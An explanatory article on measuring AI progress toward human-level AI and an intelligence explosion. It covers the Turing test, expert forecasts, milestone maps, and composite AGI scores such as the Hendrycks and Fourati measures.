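# Tracking AI progress toward human-level capability and toward a technological singularity

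## What is being tracked, and what makes a good indicator

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) meets a stated standard of human performance across a stated range of tasks. When that range includes most cognitive work, researchers usually call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress accelerates so much that nobody can predict or control its course. Companies, academic groups and governments publish a growing number of measurements relevant to how near either might be, including test scores, forecasts, economic statistics and records of how much AI research is now done by AI systems themselves.

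Human equivalence is a level of capability, whereas a singularity is a change in the rate of progress. One good measurement can show that a system has reached a level, but detecting a change in rate takes a series of measurements long enough to distinguish real acceleration from random variation. Either could also happen without the other. AI could match people at almost everything and keep improving at the pace of recent years. It could also speed up its own development while still failing at many things people do, because AI research and development (R&D) is mostly digital work with clear measures of success. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give this as one reason why companies may automate AI R&D before most other work.

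### Where the two endpoints come from

The best-known test of human equivalence is the imitation game, which Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?" An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to tell which is which. In Turing's first version, the players are a man and a woman, and a machine then takes the man's place. The standard version now has a person and a machine both try to pass as the human. Turing liked the format because the interrogator can ask about almost any field of human activity. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

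The idea of runaway machine improvement came from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though most writers date it to 1965) states the idea more fully. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

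Chan and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, now use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Their definition does not require a machine that already surpasses every human. In Good's account, machines reach human equivalence before the runaway begins, so a test of human equivalence would give early warning. But if partial automation of research can already speed up progress, that warning may come late or not at all.

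The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "the Singularity." In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he treated human equivalence as the contested step and expected more intelligent machines "shortly thereafter." He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed symptoms to watch for, including the automation of higher and higher-level jobs and the ever faster spread of ideas. More usefully, he wrote that if no singularity were coming, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil extrapolated exponential trends in technology to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later, in 2045.

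Researchers disagree about whether a singularity is plausible. Jeff Hawkins, the computer designer and neuroscientist, argues that computers can only get so big and fast, so self-improving machines would reach the same end point as ordinary progress, only somewhat sooner. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, observe that improvement in a technology tends to follow an S-curve, accelerating at first and then levelling off. Others expect each advance to be harder than the last.

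The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord accepts much of this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Their proponents claim that the explosive curve could fit a substantial stretch of progress before something stops it. An S-curve that flattens many orders of magnitude above today's level would be consistent with this claim. The main questions are therefore where the ceiling lies and whether, before progress reaches it, better AI speeds up research more than rising difficulty slows it. In a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, 29% said the intelligence-explosion argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 50% said this was unlikely or quite unlikely.

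People have since used the word "singularity" more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the world was now in the singularity, but he also described the transition as "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. Exponential growth, however fast, is steady in the sense that its percentage rate stays constant.

### Steady and accelerating growth in numbers

If a measure of AI capability doubles every 12 months, five doublings take 60 months. If instead the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, the first *n* doublings take 60 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) months, which is less than 60 for any *n*.

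| Doublings completed | Capability (start = 1) | Steady path, months | Shrinking path, months | Gap, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 21.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 29.3 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 35.4 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 60 | 40.3 | 19.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 53.6 | 66.4 |
| Infinitely many | No limit | Never | 60 | – |

After two doublings the paths differ by 2.4 months, which one delayed product launch could explain. After three they differ by nearly seven months, which careful measurement might detect, but by then almost half of the shrinking path's 60 months have passed.

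Ord retells an older and steeper example from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory. If AI systems did the work of doubling computer speeds, each doubling would also make them work twice as fast. Doublings would take two years, then one, then half a year, and the infinite series would finish in four years. Chan and colleagues calculate a milder acceleration from estimates of how AI research has responded to effort in the past. Their first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the last, so progress is ten times as fast as at the start after roughly 17 months. The calculation assumes that AI has taken over all of the research, that the historical estimates still hold, and that neither computing power nor data limits progress.

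Ord shows that a singularity in the mathematical sense requires shrinking generation times, not just shrinking doubling times. The generation time is the length of one round of the feedback loop in which one AI system helps to build the next. If each round takes six months and every new system improves on its predecessor by a larger factor than before, the doubling time falls towards zero, but only a finite number of systems can appear by any given date, and each adds a finite amount of capability. Capability reaches infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The shrinking path in the table also requires this. Something will probably limit how short a round can get, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can now take three months or more. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up for a time, settle into a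 faster but steady exponential, and later flatten out. He adds that a simple tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year, with many of the same dangers.

Growth can be faster than exponential without ever producing a singularity, as it would be if monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in the same pattern. Whether a curve has a singularity depends on its whole future course, so measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule one out without strong assumptions about the curve's shape. Ord still counts such measurements as evidence, but weak evidence when they are noisy and close to the borderline.

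Whether progress appears steady or accelerating also depends on the unit of measurement. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, and the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. A claim that AI progress is accelerating therefore means little without a stated scale. Some measures can even become infinite while a system's abilities remain limited. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite once it makes no mistakes on the tasks in question, though it may still be unable to do anything else.

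### Benchmarks, compute and efficiency

Most capability measurements start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems on the same work. The score is often the share of tasks a system completes, which cannot exceed 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to this ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. The trend on a saturated benchmark flattens even if the systems are still improving quickly.

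Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Chan and colleagues distinguish training efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less compute to bring a system to a given level of capability, from inference efficiency, which rises when a system at that level needs less compute to run. They cite an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, a more than sixfold increase per year. At that rate, a developer that also doubled its compute over the year could train as though it had nearly thirteen times its original compute. Researchers call this combination of compute and algorithmic efficiency effective compute.

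Compute can grow simply because companies spend more, so its growth is poor evidence that AI is speeding up AI. Efficiency is a better indicator, because developers can use a software improvement almost at once, whereas they usually have to wait years for factories to produce better hardware. But the effects of compute and efficiency are hard to separate in the historical record, because both grew together and some software advances help mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. Some of the progress that analysts credit to better algorithms may therefore depend on greater compute.

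### Judging an indicator

Modern versions of Turing's game show several ways an indicator can fall short. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games, each with a five-minute limit. In every game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side, then chose the one that seemed human. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, in 73% of its games when its instructions included a persona. They chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%, which suggests they were not just guessing. GPT-4.5 thus comfortably exceeded the success rate Turing had forecast, about twenty-five years after the date he gave.

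A good indicator measures what its makers say it measures. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games, tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%, and justified their verdicts most often by linguistic style. Jones and Bergen accordingly describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. Substitutability matters in practice, for fraud among other things, but passing the test falls far short of showing human-level performance across most cognitive work.

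The result also depended heavily on the persona prompt, which asked for a young, introverted character who used slang. Without it, interrogators judged the same model, GPT-4.5, to be the human in only 36% of games. Developers can game any indicator whose score they can raise without improving the underlying ability. Fixed benchmarks have a similar problem, because a system may have memorised the answers. The test also saturates, because once interrogators pick the machine more often than the person, a higher score measures how convincing the machine is and adds little about how close it is to human level.

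Indicators also differ in timing. A leading indicator changes early enough before an event for people to act, while a lagging one confirms what has already happened. Vinge's automation of high-level jobs would probably lag, because firms take time to reorganise around a new technology. Forecasts have a poor record as leading indicators, with some dates too early and others too late. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* cites a 1957 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 2014 AI researchers thought that a program might need another ten years to beat the best human players of the board game Go, but DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in under two. Transpolitica concludes that a large shift in a forecast is more informative than the date itself, which seems right, provided the question has stayed the same.

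The earliest signs of self-acceleration will probably appear inside the companies that build the systems, since staff there use new models before anyone else does. Chan and colleagues expect much of the relevant data to exist only there, and they find that companies' voluntary reporting is incomplete and uneven. Anyone can check Jones and Bergen's result against the anonymised transcripts they published, but it is weak evidence about acceleration. A company's records of its own research are much better evidence, though outsiders may have no way to verify them.

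An indicator should also inform a decision. Turing gave his game a threshold and a date but tied no action to either. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times. If a developer's generation time fell from six months to six weeks, it would have much less time to test one model before starting on the next. A regulator could decide in advance how short the generation time must be to trigger extra checks.

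## Asking experts: early-warning milestones and forecasting panels

Nobody can directly measure how far away human-level AI or an intelligence explosion is, so researchers often ask experts. Some researchers ask which abilities AI would have to gain along the way, then watch for those abilities. Others ask for probabilities and dates, then track how the answers change and how well they match events.

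### From limitations to a map of milestones

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a three-step method for finding the milestones most worth watching, which they call canaries after the birds that coal miners took underground to warn them of bad air. They argue that surveys asking experts for dates show how widely the experts disagree, but not why or what would change their minds. They tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require.

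The first step is to collect milestones. In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, an earlier account of the same trial, Cremer and Whittlestone drew on interviews with 25 experts. Nine worked in machine learning and five in other computer science related to AI, and the rest came from fields such as cognitive psychology, philosophy, neuroscience and animal cognition. The interviewers asked what deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, would never be able to do, and which of its limits other people overlooked. They did not ask for a route to human-level AI, because few people are trained to predict one. Cremer and Whittlestone then rewrote each limitation as an ability still to be gained, which gave them 34 milestones, including grammar, causal reasoning, mathematical reasoning and learning from small amounts of data.

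The second step is to draw a map of how the milestones depend on one another. An arrow from one ability to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely. For example, Cremer and Whittlestone supposed that a system must handle abstract concepts before it can account for things it cannot observe, and must account for those things before it can reason well about causes.

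In the third step, the researchers look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, or for a bottleneck that blocks the way to something important. These are the canaries. The 2021 paper names three:

- **Symbol-like representations:** the ability to split what the system perceives into separate abstract parts and attach reusable symbols to them. On the map this supports grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and memory.
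- **Flexible memory:** the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it in new situations and revise it. A system would need this to keep learning as new data arrives. It would also need it to plan when rewards come long after the actions that earned them, because it must remember what it did.
- **Positing unobservables:** the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions.

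A varied group of experts is supposed to draw the map together, argue over it and vote where they cannot agree. In the trial, Cremer and Whittlestone drew it alone, and they call their map far from definitive. Their earlier paper used the same 25 interviews but named only the first two canaries, so the result depends partly on how they drew the arrows.

### How many canaries have current systems reached?

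Cremer and Whittlestone defined their canaries in words and set no tests or pass marks, so the evidence that any has been reached is indirect. It is strongest for symbol-like representations, because systems now do well at abilities that the map places after them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites an OpenAI model's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Models have also improved at everyday language work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how AI models handled over 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

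If the arrows on the map are right, current systems must have made substantial progress on symbol-like representations. But the arrows may be wrong, and the models may have learned mathematics and grammar another way. We can't tell which is true without a separate test for symbol-like representations.

Flexible memory looked much further off in 2025. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) identified storing new long-term memories as a critical weakness of the systems it assessed, including GPT-5. A model can complete a long task and start the next one having learned nothing from it. Developers can have a system save notes and reread them later, but it is unclear from the canary's definition whether that counts as flexible memory. It is even harder to judge whether a model can posit unobservables, because a model that correctly explains a character's intentions may be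 using the concept of intention or reproducing patterns from similar stories.

Mertens and colleagues also tested an idea close to the one behind canaries, that AI progress arrives in sudden jumps. They found little evidence of jumps confined to narrow groups of tasks, and performance instead rose gradually across many tasks at once. This counts against the expectation that a single breakthrough will quickly unlock a whole group of abilities. It does not rule out such a breakthrough, because the study covered only tasks that language models could already attempt, and a missing ability such as flexible memory might matter most for the tasks it left out.

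### Forecasts as a measure of surprise

People's reports that AI progress surprised them are hard to weigh, but a dated forecast makes the surprise measurable because anyone can compare it with the outcome. A panel that predicts too little progress once may just have had bad luck, but one that does so repeatedly is underestimating the pace.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the most systematic attempt to collect such forecasts. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year series of monthly surveys of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The same questions go to members of the public and to superforecasters, who predicted accurately in earlier forecasting tournaments. Forecasts spread widely around the panel's medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025)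 attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel's latest AGI forecast appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The organisers asked how likely most panelists were to agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when they would agree if they did.

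The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI and, assuming it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. A forecaster who held exactly the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065, the year by which experts gave a 75% chance on the same assumption. Journalists can easily mistake 2050 for the year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving.

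The same survey showed how quickly a short-range forecast can become outdated. The organisers asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. In under three weeks, more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened.

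One early result does not prove a bias, but the organisers had seen a similar pattern before. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Panelists have also raised their own estimates of AI's impact. The organisers asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, and asked them again about nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so a change in panel membership cannot explain the shift.

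### Two other sets of dates

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, runs a question about "weakly general AI" and a stricter one about the first general AI system. Only the stricter question includes a robotics test. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for the weaker question and October 2032 for the stricter one, with nearly 2,000 forecasters on each.

Both dates are much closer than forecasters once expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts of this kind had moved from 50 years away to five by 2025, even with robotics included. The review comes from the research organisation RAND. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and researchers checked and revised it. If the five-year figure applies to the stricter question, the forecast date for that question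 has since moved about two years later.

Individual forecasters have changed direction too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) reports that only one of the forecasters in its collection moved his AGI date closer during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it closer. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five groups of forecasters, found a clearer trend over a longer period, with every group shortening its estimates in recent years. The review considered none of the forecasts especially reliable.

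Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures from the latest results, released in September 2026. The team sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. The date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one.

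The survey went out in December 2024, so its results were 21 months old when they appeared. The AI Impacts team also thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws names. The survey is useful for tracking how opinion has changed since 2016, but it doesn't reliably show what researchers think after the advances of 2025 and 2026.

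| Forecasters | What must happen | When they answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that AI meets the panel's AGI definition | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes a set of tests without robotics | By July 2026 | August 2028 |
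| Metaculus, stricter question | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | By July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Published AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Published AI researchers | All occupations become fully automatable | December 2024 | 2098 |

### How wording changes the answer

The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Yet the researchers surveyed put the second 56 years after the first. According to Portfolio, the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though different definitions and ways of asking may explain part of it. Some respondents may think of a job as more than the sum of its tasks, or may have had the slow spread of technology in mind.

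Forecasts of the same event can differ depending on how the question is framed. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of arriving, and others for the probability that it will arrive by a given year. Both versions should produce the same probability curve. Sarma and colleagues find that differences in framing can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years, even when the milestone's definition stays the same.

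Experts give much earlier dates for AGI when it is defined more loosely. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll. The sample is small, and its members differ from LEAP's experts, but much of the gap between "already here" and 2050 probably comes from LEAP's requirement that AI beat top professionals in every non-physical occupation.

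The LEAP organisers had a different problem with an early question about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. They asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each scenario as the best match, but initially presented the answers as the probability of each scenario, which is a different quantity. Someone who expected 30% of the panel to choose "slow progress" would answer 30% however confident they were in that share. After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of the results.

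### What researchers expect from automated AI research

Interviews can uncover reasoning that a survey misses. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, about AI systems that contribute to AI research. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine came from universities, and the rest came from other companies or nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a list of 14 questions about how AI would speed up research, which milestones would show this, whether companies would release such systems, and what risks and safeguards the participants saw.

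Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and eventually runs whole research projects. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out experiments and deciding which ideas are worth testing, and often expected the second to be harder. Twenty counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

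Company researchers and academics differed most over the obstacles ahead. Most of those at leading companies thought steady improvements to current methods would be enough. Academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, but a PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field.

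Every respondent from a leading company said that people there regularly discussed AI improving itself. Some academics had hardly considered it, and one said that raising it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Company researchers pointed to their direct experience of fast progress, and some noted that people who already believe in fast progress tend to join these companies. Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

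Company staff are probably the better source on what current systems can do. Their long-range predictions deserve more caution, because enthusiasm may have drawn them to the company and they have a stake in its success. The interviews cannot show how common either view is, because Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random and found some of them by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion."

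### Do milestones need dates?

Critics of expert judgement point out that experts read the same papers, use the same methods and can all be wrong together. Sarma and colleagues are somewhat reassured on this point because surveys, forecasting sites and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. But forecasters in all these groups follow the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

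Supporters of canaries can reply that a milestone is useful if we know what it must precede, even if we can't predict when it will arrive. If flexible memory must come before continual learning, the arrival of flexible memory is a useful warning whether it happens in 2027 or 2040. The interviews give this argument some support, since participants who disagreed about timing often described the same sequence.

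Experts can share blind spots about order too. The 34 milestones from the earlier interviews did not include the ability to write computer programs. By 2025, most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected programming to be the first major step towards automated AI research. The earlier interviews were about human-level AI in general, which partly explains the omission. Still, anyone who tracked only those milestones would have missed what many researchers now regard as the leading sign. Cremer and Whittlestone also cite an earlier survey in which experts found many different orderings of milestones plausible.

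The order of milestones also doesn't show how much time a warning gives. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that very rapid progress could follow some canaries, leaving little time to prepare. A regulator that needs a year to set up inspections has to know whether the next step is likely to take three months or three years. Officials might not act on a warning even if they had a date, but they cannot plan a response without at least a rough one.

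A better approach combines the two methods by asking forecasters how much a milestone would change their forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects, the estimate rose to 18%, apparently from the superforecasters' 8%. If that is the right baseline, the milestone more than doubles the probability, but reaching it would be far from proof that an intelligence explosion had begun.

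A good milestone also needs a clear test. Interview participants suggested several, such as whether an AI system can train a modest-sized language model almost entirely by itself, or write 10,000 lines of code without an error. Sarma and colleagues propose that once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or does more than half of AI research, governments should reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress. The first condition is easier to check, because "half of AI research" could mean half of the hours, the tasks or the useful results.

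However, one forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a threshold becomes, the less closely it tracks the danger that people care about. For example, a system might write 10,000 correct lines of code and still be unable to choose a worthwhile experiment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone closer to the underlying concern, the "Automated Coder," which is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This captures practical value well, but no company is likely to run the test, and outsiders would have to guess the result.

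Outsiders may also lose access to the systems themselves. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release the models publicly.

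## Scoring AI against people: the ten-ability AGI score and ARC-AGI

Forecasts of AGI rest on judgement, but researchers can also test existing systems against human performance. Some divide human thinking into separate abilities and test AI on each, while others look for puzzles that people find easy and machines find hard. Both approaches need a definition of AGI, and people who define it differently can accept the same results and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

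### Competing definitions of AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. More recently, Hendrycks and colleagues have defined AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its thinking. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines it as an AI that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. A system that knew a great deal but learned slowly might nearly meet the Hendrycks definition but fall far short of ARC Prize's.

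Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered AGI to be AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject this financial definition because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

The lack of agreement was obvious in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Gary Marcus, an AI critic and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions." In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester agreed that Huang never defined the term, but used a looser definition to conclude that AGI had arrived. It also criticised Marcus for using ten requirements from a bet, several of which it considers closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

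Detailed definitions leave room for argument too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the Hendrycks definition does not require an AI to act on its own initiative, or specify whether an AI that performs well only when prompted would qualify.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has shaped almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals. The theory draws on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

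One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and built their ten domains from the rest. That version counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Each domain is worth 10% of the total, so the split doubles the weight of long-term memory.

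| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
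| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Identify the higher of two notes | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

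Each domain divides its ten points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation, which covers the card-sorting task.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote descriptions of tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the answers, especially if graders reword the questions. But two careful graders may give the same system different totals.

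GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from images and sound, which GPT-4 could not handle at all. Long-term memory storage did not improve. By August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had not added any newer models to their project page, so systems released since GPT-5 have no official total. In October 2025, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

A score of 100% describes someone who has mastered everything on the list, and many well-educated adults would fall short of it. The scale does not come from a sample of human scores, so GPT-5's total of 57% does not mean that it outperforms 57% of people. Burnell and colleagues make the related criticism that existing tests of progress toward AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance.

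### Is a sum the right rule?

Suppose System A scores 100% in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage, while System B scores 90% in all ten. Both score 90% overall. System A would give better answers to self-contained questions, but in a job lasting several weeks it would forget every correction by the next session. System B would make more mistakes at first but could learn from them.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a 90% total and no long-term storage would have a form of "amnesia," and they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total. They also warn that developers can hide the weakness, for example by giving a model a very long context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) and loading it with everything from earlier sessions. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive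 and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the sum with a rule that penalises uneven profiles. It uses the generalised mean of the *n* domain scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, and at −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Since a zero would break some of these calculations, Fourati replaces it with a millionth of a percentage point. The two imaginary systems then score as follows:

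| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 90% | 90% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 16% | 90% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 90% |
| Lowest domain score | 0% | 90% |

Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

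These rules correctly separate A from B, but they are very sensitive near zero. If System A's storage score rose from zero to just 1%, its geometric mean would jump from 16% to 63%, though its memory would still be almost useless. The 16% also depends on the tiny number that Fourati substitutes for zero. Fourati also argues that the stricter score is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support because there is no reason a score covering ten abilities should equal a score on one kind of puzzle.

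The choice of rule affects how close a system appears to be to AGI, which is what people usually want to know. It doesn't affect when a system reaches AGI under this definition, because every rule gives 100% only when all ten domains are at 100%. A sum tracks overall progress reasonably well, but anyone using the score to make a decision should also look at the lowest domain. For example, a regulator worried about AI systems that learn on the job would get an earlier warning from a rise in long-term storage than from a rise in the total.

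### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) divides progress into stages based on a system's performance and its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can handle. The performance levels are based on percentiles of human performance. A program that plays chess better than any human would rank very high on performance but very low on generality.

In the 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues set out how to compare AI with people, and they list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Mathematics and speed are separate domains in the Hendrycks score but are not among the ten faculties, though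 Burnell and colleagues do want evaluators to record speed.

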